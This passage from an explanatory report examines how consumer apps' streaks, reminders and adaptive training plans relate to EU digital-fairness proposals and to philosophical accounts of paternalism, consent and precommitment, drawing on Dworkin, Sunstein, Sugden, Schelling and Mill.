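Of the rules in the proposed Digital Fairness Act, those on addictive design come closest to covering streaks. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, point out that this proposal and the separately proposed KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, users would be able to turn addictive features off. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, says the proposal defines these as features that lead to "compulsive" or "excessive" use. It objects that no clinical evidence shows they cause addiction, and that the same definition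 could describe a gripping book.

A streak might or might not meet that definition. Five minutes of Spanish a day is hardly excessive, but doing a lesson in the middle of a date to save a streak looks compulsive. Regulators would have to decide whether to judge the feature by its effect on typical users or on the users it affects most.

An off switch would have helped Vassell, who could have hidden the counter and kept the lessons instead of breaking her 650-day streak. It would do less for Josh, who opens the app only for the number, and nothing for anyone who doesn't think they have a problem. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), writing for the campaign group European Digital Rights in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, makes a related objection that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. Requiring companies to keep such features off by default would shift that work, but many people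 who benefit from streaks would lose them because they would never find the setting.

The proposal could affect Streak Freezes too. Sellers would have to show the real-money value of anything priced in a virtual currency that people pay for. In products that children are known to use, these currencies would be turned off for minors until a parent approved them. If that covered Duolingo's gems, a child would need a parent's permission to buy a Streak Freeze with them, so the rule might make her streak easier to lose.

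### Harms that fall outside these rules

The most serious case is an honest mistake about training load. A runner who fractures her shin while following an app's plan might get help from product safety rules or sue for compensation, but she would have to prove that the plan caused the fracture, rather than her own extra runs or an injury that began months earlier. Neither the AI Act's bans nor the FDA's guidance requires the company to check whether its plans cause injuries before selling them.

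These laws don't clearly protect a user's stated limits either. If a runner enters three days a week and the app schedules four, the app has not manipulated her, since she can see the fourth run on her calendar. She would have a better complaint if the company had advertised that it would respect her choice. An app may also keep asking after she has said no, if it does so openly and doesn't seriously harm her.

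The law is even harder to apply when a proxy slowly replaces a user's goal. Josh knows what he is doing, loses a few minutes a day and may pay nothing. To act, a regulator would have to say that his reason for opening the app is bad.

Even in Europe, Article 5 does little to help a pupil who is stuck because her software requires 20 correct answers in a row. The software doesn't read her face or hide anything from her. If she cries, the ban on inferring emotions stops the school from using a camera to detect that she is upset, but it doesn't require an adult to be in the room to notice.

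## When pushing people toward their own goals is paternalistic

A company can obey all of these laws and still treat its users like children. Suppose the runner who entered a marathon in January tells her training app one evening in March that she is staying in, and the app keeps messaging her. Nobody has deceived her, and a run would probably do her good. If the company has wronged her, it did so by putting its own judgment, or hers from January, above the decision she has just made.

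### Three conditions, and an app she chose

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin says that one party acts paternalistically toward another when three things are true:

1. The act interferes with the other person's liberty or autonomy.
2. The other person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will make that person better off.

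The acting party here is the company, since a training app has no beliefs about anyone's good.

Dworkin thinks a warning label on a cigarette packet doesn't interfere with a smoker's liberty or autonomy, so a single reminder to go running presumably doesn't interfere with a runner's. His clear cases of interference include threats, lies, and withholding information that someone has a right to have. An app that shortens tomorrow's long run without telling the runner probably belongs with these, because she can't object to a cut she doesn't know about. Repeated messages after she refuses to run are harder to classify, because she is still free to stay home but the app keeps bothering her.

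Installing an app doesn't mean consenting to everything it does. A user who installs an app that promises an adaptive plan agrees that her plan will change, but not to changes that nobody tells her about. Dworkin's second condition covers people who neither consent nor refuse because they don't know what is happening. Similarly, turning on reminders in January doesn't mean she has agreed to a third reminder on a night when she has already answered.

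The condition about motives means that many companies' pushes don't count as paternalistic. For example, a company that sends streak reminders partly to raise its count of daily users isn't acting only for the user's good. Such reminders may be worse than paternalistic ones, because a user has more reason to complain when a company pushes her for its own profit. Dworkin asks whether "only" is too strong, since lawmakers often have several reasons for one rule. Companies nearly always have several reasons too, so it makes sense to call a push paternalistic if the company would defend it as good for the user.

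Philosophers divide paternalism in two ways that matter for apps. Soft paternalists accept interference only to find out whether a person is acting voluntarily and knows the facts, and if so, they let her go ahead. Hard paternalists think it is sometimes right to stop her even then. The second division is between correcting a person's means and overruling her ends. Requiring a seat belt corrects the means of someone who prefers safety to convenience, while requiring a helmet overrules the ends of a motorcyclist who would truly rather feel the wind in his hair.

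| | Interferes with means | Interferes with ends |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | The app holds back a 25 km run until she confirms that she knows it is far beyond her recent longest | The app asks whether she chose the marathon herself or a friend talked her into it, and plans it if she says it was her choice |
| Hard | The app refuses the 25 km run even after she confirms, because a fracture would cost her the marathon | The app won't plan a marathon at all, because the company thinks shorter races are better for her |

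Apps mostly interfere with how users pursue their goals, because users choose the goals themselves. The exception is a goal that looks like a symptom, such as Elisa's wish to be thinner. Even a soft paternalist could allow a company to refuse to help with such a goal.

### The defence from consent

A company has a short reply to anyone who accuses it of pushing users too hard:

1. The user declared the goal.
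2. The push serves that goal.
3. The user can leave whenever she likes.
4. Therefore the company overrides nothing.

In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who developed the idea of nudges with the economist Richard Thaler, illustrates this with a GPS device. The driver enters the destination, and the device picks the route. Sunstein calls this paternalism about means, and thinks it is usually harmless because it respects people's ends.

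He was answering *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), by another economist, Sugden. In a rejoinder, Sugden denies that the GPS is paternalistic. He argues that the driver has hired expertise, as people do when they employ a mechanic or a gardener, and that the word "paternalism" loses its meaning if it covers such cases. On this view, a training app is a cheap coach, and the company doesn't need to call it paternalistic or apologize for it.

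Sugden seems right about the GPS, but the comparison justifies apps only to the extent that they behave like one. When a driver ignores a GPS, it works out a new route without reminding him of the 36 days on which he followed its directions. Each premise of the defence can also fail.

The goal that the user declared may be out of date. John Stuart Mill, the classic critic of paternalism, held that people are usually the best judges of their own interests, but he made an exception for someone who decides irrevocably now what will be best at some distant time. Dworkin, in an older essay also called *Paternalism*, quotes Mill's reason, which is that the presumption in favour of a person's own judgment holds only when that judgment rests on "actual, and especially on present, personal experience". By March the runner has that experience, so Mill's reasoning favours her judgment then over the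 one she made in January. Her goal is far from irrevocable, since she can edit it, but the app won't edit it for her.

Nickel and Spahn, in *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology*, trace this problem to design. Designers usually build in their guesses about users' values, and users can't answer back as they could in a conversation, where either person can persuade the other. Nickel and Spahn want technology that adapts to users' values and worries as they come up. A training app could go some way toward this by asking once a month whether the user still wants to run the marathon.

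A push may also fail to serve the goal. Williams, who had earlier asked when a nudge becomes a push, opens *Freedom and Persuasion in the Attention Economy* (2017) with a faulty GPS. It takes the driver a few blocks off course, then miles off, and finally plots a route home that ends in another city. Anyone would return such a GPS, but people tolerate the same fault in technology that directs their attention. The apps in this report fail more subtly. They start with the user's goal but push toward a proxy for it, so someone who set out to learn Spanish ends up with a 1,000-day streak instead.

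A push toward someone's own goal is not justified just because it works. Suppose a training app reported a runner's 10 km time as two minutes slower than it was, because she trains harder when she is disappointed. She might run a better marathon, but she would have made every decision about her training on false information, and wanting to finish a marathon is not agreeing to that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says any sensible view must distinguish good done to people with their consent from good thrust upon them. Someone who declares a goal has usually said very little about which methods they accept.

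Jacobs responds to the argument that users can just delete an app by pointing to what they lose when they leave. A runner who deletes hers three weeks before the race loses her plan when she most needs it. In his 1982 lecture *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling worried that once people can prove their self-restraint, employers, courts and spouses will start to demand the proof. Deleting the app is also a crude remedy for someone who likes the plan but hates the messages. And the freedom to leave doesn't settle whether the company overrode a user on a given night, just as a patient's freedom to change doctors doesn't change the fact that her doctor ignored her refusal during an examination.

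The defence works well for a push that the user knows about, still wants, and can switch off without losing the app's other features. That covers much of what these apps do, but not the third message in March.

### Better off, as judged by themselves

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein proposed that a nudge should make people better off, as judged by themselves. That standard might cover pushing people toward their own goals. Sunstein says the standard is meant to constrain paternalism, and that he and Thaler never intended to deny being paternalists.

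He applies it to some invented people. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his pills, so his doctor texts him reminders, and he is glad of them. Ted wants to quit smoking but can't until the government puts frightening pictures on cigarette packs, and he is glad he quit. Luke and Ted both wanted the result beforehand. Mary is different because she would approve of whichever health plan her insurer chose as her default. If it signs her up for a cheap plan with limited cover, she likes it, and if it signs her up for an expensive plan with generous cover, she likes that one just as much.

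A runner can be like any of the three. If she forgets to run, she is like Luke, and the app can remind her as his doctor reminds him. If she struggles to get out of the door and wishes she didn't, she is like Ted. But on a wet evening she may be more like Mary, pleased with herself if the app persuades her to run and happy to stay in if it gives her the evening off. Software that learned from her ratings the next morning would register approval whatever it had done. Sunstein concedes that in Mary's case the standard rules out only the options she would dislike, and that choosing among the rest requires some direct inquiry into her welfare.

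Sugden makes a deeper objection, arguing that Thaler and Sunstein switch between two meanings of "as judged by themselves". One meaning is what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, which economists call latent preferences. This idea assumes that inside each person is a rational agent with settled wishes that faulty psychology obstructs. Sugden sees no psychological grounds for believing in this agent. In Thaler and Sunstein's cafeteria example, customers choose whatever is displayed most prominently. If customers who made no errors would also be swayed by the display, nobody can say what they "really" want independently of it.

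Correcting the runner's errors would not settle how much she cares about a marathon compared with an evening on the sofa. Even if she knew the exact chance of injury and exactly how much fitness she loses by missing a run, she would still have to decide that, and there may be no answer until she does.

The other meaning covers people who admit to weak self-control. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests were devouring, and they thanked him. Sugden accepts such cases but doubts that they are common. He imagines Jane, who is overweight and usually picks cake over fruit although she knows what dieticians advise. If asked why, she would be inviting a nudge only if she said that she can't resist. She might equally say that her fat grandparents lived to a great age, that expert advice keeps changing, that she will eat better in a few years, or that she doesn't believe in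 being obsessive about resolutions.

Sunstein surveyed about 200 people online, and 70% agreed that they had some self-control issue, while 22% disagreed. Sugden replies that very minor issues would be enough for someone to agree, and that the question began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would prefer to count how many people use tools to restrain themselves. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, a "panic button" that locks gamblers out for a fixed time locked about 3,000 accounts a week. That is one user in 900 each week, or at most about 6% in a year if nobody pressed it twice. But most of the firm's users may have had no gambling problem, and compulsive gamblers may be the least likely to press the button.

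General approval of nudges is also weak evidence, because people may want them for others. Another paper called *Better off, as judged by themselves*, about whether people support nudges for their own behaviour, cites a review of government health measures in which support was highest among people who didn't have the targeted habit.

Sugden's doubts have less force against apps than against governments. A government nudges everyone in the cafeteria, while a training app nudges people who went looking for one, often because they don't trust themselves to train alone. His point about the missing inner agent still applies in full, so a company can't justify the third message by appealing to what the runner deep down prefers. It can ask her how hard she wants the app to push and act on her answer. Her answer is a decision, so she can change it.

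### When an earlier self may bind a later one

Odysseus wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. *The intimate contest for self-command* (Schelling, 1980) opens with this episode, and the social theorist Jon Elster named his book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) after it. Dworkin thinks the crew may refuse to untie Odysseus even if he says he has changed his mind, because that change is what he wanted to guard against.

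Tying oneself down in this way is called precommitment. Schelling distinguishes it from ordinary planning with the example of a hotel guest who knows he will want to watch a film tonight. Normally he would make sure his room has a television, but a guest who wants to stop himself from watching asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra for it. Likewise, a runner who moves Sunday's long run because she will be tired after a wedding is planning for her later wishes, while one who tells the app "don't let me off on weeknights" is planning against them.

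Schelling is unsure whether the self that makes plans is more truly the person than the self that stays on the sofa. He reports Elster's reason for favoring the planner, which is that the planning self takes steps to constrain the other, while the other cares only about the present episode. Schelling recalls a film of *Moby Dick* in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns his wound closed. Ahab pleads with them to stop, but afterwards bears them no grudge. Schelling first thought this an easy case, since he too would thank the sailors, but then noticed that he was saying so without a hot iron coming toward him. Similarly, he writes about people who can't get up in the morning only when he is awake, so the self that would rather stay in bed has no say. He concludes that in favoring the Ahab who wants to live, he is taking sides and hasn't measured whether the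 life is worth the pain.

An app's setup screen has this bias. People fill it in when they feel like the kind of person who runs marathons.

American law mostly doesn't enforce promises people make to themselves. Schelling points out that a weight-loss resort can't legally keep a guest who asks to leave, even if the guest signed up precisely so that it would. He would like some careful experiments with enforcing such promises, such as a contract that lets a parachuting instructor push a student out of the plane. But he sees several dangers. A person's worse self may make the promise and bind the better one. A man who swore off cigarettes may learn that he is dying and has little reason left to quit. An emergency may make a promise harmful to keep, and people with power over someone may extract a "voluntary" vow.

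These dangers suggest when an app may hold a user to her earlier word:

- She asked for it, and named the kind of moment she had in mind. Declaring a goal isn't enough. Odysseus told his crew a good deal more than that he wanted to get home.
- Her later wish is the one she foresaw. A bad mood on a wet evening qualifies, and a new pain in the shin doesn't.
- The arrangement ends, as it did for Odysseus once the ship had passed the island.
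- She can cancel it, perhaps with a delay until the next morning. Schelling notes that lawmakers already use delays against impulsive decisions, and a night's sleep is a long time in the life of a bad mood.

Companies would still have to turn some requests down. For example, a user with an eating disorder may ask an app to hold her to 900 calories a day, a goal her illness has already shaped.

A simpler proposal is that a present refusal always wins. Software can follow this rule perfectly, and it protects people whose pain no watch can detect. But the runner might write in January, "On weeknights I always say I'm too tired. Ask me twice more before you believe me." If she taps "Not today" on a Tuesday and the app stops asking at once, it fails to do what she requested for this situation, and it is hard to see how that protects her autonomy.

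A narrower version of the proposal still holds. If the runner wrote in January that the app could keep asking after she refused, it can ask twice more when she refuses to run on Tuesday, and then it should stop. She gave up only a quick end to the conversation, and she can still refuse to run however many messages the app sends. If she wrote nothing in January, the app should stop at her first refusal.

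Money makes this harder. Suppose she also agreed to give $50 to charity for every run she skips. She can still refuse to run, but she shouldn't have to pay because she is injured. Schelling saw the same problem with a contract that would keep someone in a cell until he sobered up or lost weight. When he screams for release, someone else has to find out why. An app can check only by asking, and she could invent a sore shin to save $50. The company should believe her anyway, since a false excuse means one missed run, while disbelief could lead to a fracture. It should also never collect the $50 itself, because it would then earn more when she fails. With sleep restriction, an excuse is hard to tell from a real danger, because a patient who refuses his late bedtime may be reporting that he is too exhausted to drive.

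### The right to run risks

An app can also override users in the opposite way, by stopping them when they want to go on. Suppose the runner's longest run in the past month is 12 km, and she asks for 25 km on Sunday because a friend is visiting. The app tells her that jumps of this size are associated with more injuries. She understands this and still wants to do the run.

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill discusses a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an official may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only dangerous, and not certain to collapse, only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others may warn him but not forcibly stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

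Running injuries are never certain in Mill's sense. Based on the Garmin study's figures, her risk of injury on Sunday is roughly one in 200, if the jump itself causes the extra injuries. So under Mill's rule, the company should warn her and then plan the run.

Mill's exception for excitement may cover a runner 18 km into a good day, or one who treats a green recovery score as a dare. Sometimes the company's own badges and streaks caused the excitement. A company that has worked a user up to run through pain can't then excuse itself by saying that she chose freely.

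The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, whom Dworkin quotes, doubted Mill's picture of adults who know their own minds. He thought Mill gave the average person "too much of the psychology of a middle-aged man" with fixed desires. Dworkin admits that he neglects to fasten his seat belt. He has done the same rough calculation as everyone else but ignores it, because he knows the risk without quite feeling it.

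In *Against Autonomy* (2012), the philosopher Sarah Conly uses weaknesses like these to defend outright coercion. She argues that people are predictably bad at choosing the means to their own ends, so a law that takes away a bad option, such as cigarettes, can help them get what they want. She sets four conditions: the behaviour must work against the person's long-term ends, the measure must be effective, its benefits must exceed its costs, and it must be the most efficient way to get the result.

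A hard lock on Sunday's run meets the first condition, since a fracture would end the marathon, but it has trouble meeting the others. The runner can leave her phone at home and run 25 km anyway, without the app's advice about pace. Based on the Danish figures, an app would have to hold back about 350 such runs to prevent one injury. Conly is also writing about laws, which legislators have to defend to voters, whereas a company answers to its investors and to the subscriber it is overruling.

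Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, gives two replies that liberals make to paternalists. One is that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, and the other is that people have a right to run their own lives, whatever the consequences. The first reply is strong here because the predictions are so poor. Schramme (2023), in *Why Health-enhancing Nudges Fail*, goes further and argues that nobody can know which choices improve a particular person's health as a whole. That seems too strong for someone with a diagnosed stress fracture, but reasonable for a healthy runner choosing between a run and a friend's visit.

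The appeal to rights doesn't depend on forecasts, so it would still apply if an app could predict injuries perfectly. To decide whether it applies, Dworkin looks at how much a restriction takes away. Requiring seat belts takes almost nothing from a driver, while banning mountain climbing could take away something central to a person's life, and he holds that people are entitled to take some very great risks. For an app, shortening a routine run by 2 km is closer to requiring a seat belt, while refusing to plan a marathon is closer to banning mountain climbing. Dworkin also puts the burden of proof on whoever restricts, and requires the least restrictive method that works, even if it is expensive.

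Unlike a state, an app can decline to help without forbidding anything. A coach who says "I won't write you that session, and here is why" leaves the runner free to do it. Open refusal is therefore a fairly mild override, and companies can use it with less certainty than Mill's bridge example requires. This reasoning doesn't justify an app secretly swapping in an easier session.

### Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's rules

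Designers have had a code for such decisions since the early days of persuasive technology. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander (1999), in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology*, wrote eight principles, which come to this:

1. Never aim at an outcome that would be unethical if someone reached it without the technology.
2. Never act from a motive that would be unethical in ordinary persuasion.
3. Take responsibility for every reasonably predictable outcome.
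4. Respect users' privacy at least as much as your own.
5. Look hard at any technology that passes personal information to a third party.
6. Disclose your motives, methods and intended outcomes, unless disclosure would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. Never misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. Never try to persuade people of something that you wouldn't consent to be persuaded of yourself.

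They treat the principles as risk factors, so that a design becomes more suspect with each one it breaks.

The rule about predictable outcomes works best. If someone persuades a stranger to eat a kumquat and the stranger has an allergic reaction, Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander would blame the persuader if the allergy were common, but not if it were very rare. A company with two million runners can't predict which of them will get hurt, but it can predict that some will, and that beginners and people returning from a long break are at higher risk. The runners' consent to the plan doesn't remove the company's duty to find out how often its plans injure people.

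The ban on misinforming users also stands, but for a better reason than the one they give. Their example is a bathroom scale that understates a teenage girl's weight to protect her from an eating disorder. They object that if she finds out, she may stop trusting any such device. But the lie would wrong her even if she never found out, because she would be making decisions about her own body based on false figures.

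The exception to disclosure is the weakest part of the code. Consent is a defence only if users know what they agreed to, and the exception permits secrecy in the cases where they might object. The exception may also be unnecessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people learned that someone had picked it for its effectiveness. That one study can't show that guilt-inducing reminders would still work if users were told about them, but if they didn't, that would be a reason to stop sending them.

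The golden rule at the end is neither necessary nor sufficient for ethical design. As Jacobs noted, a designer can follow it and still harm Elisa. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander describe a father who smokes a pack a day and designs something to help his son quit, though he wouldn't consent to the same persuasion himself. The father does nothing wrong, even though he breaks the rule. What matters is whether the son would agree to the persuasion, and Nickel and Spahn's proposal that the technology should adjust to the user's own values gets closer to that.

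The rules on outcomes and motives are sound, but they exclude few of these apps, since a marathon is a worthwhile goal and most companies have mixed motives. The privacy rules matter more than they seem to, because it is harder for users to leave an app when an employer or a relative can see that they have left.

None of the eight covers what to do when the user says no. The closest guidance concerns the simulated babies that schools give teenagers to discourage early parenthood. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander suggest adding an emergency shut-off switch, because the baby might cry all night before an important exam. Training, sleep and language apps need the same switch, and users should be able to use it without explaining why.
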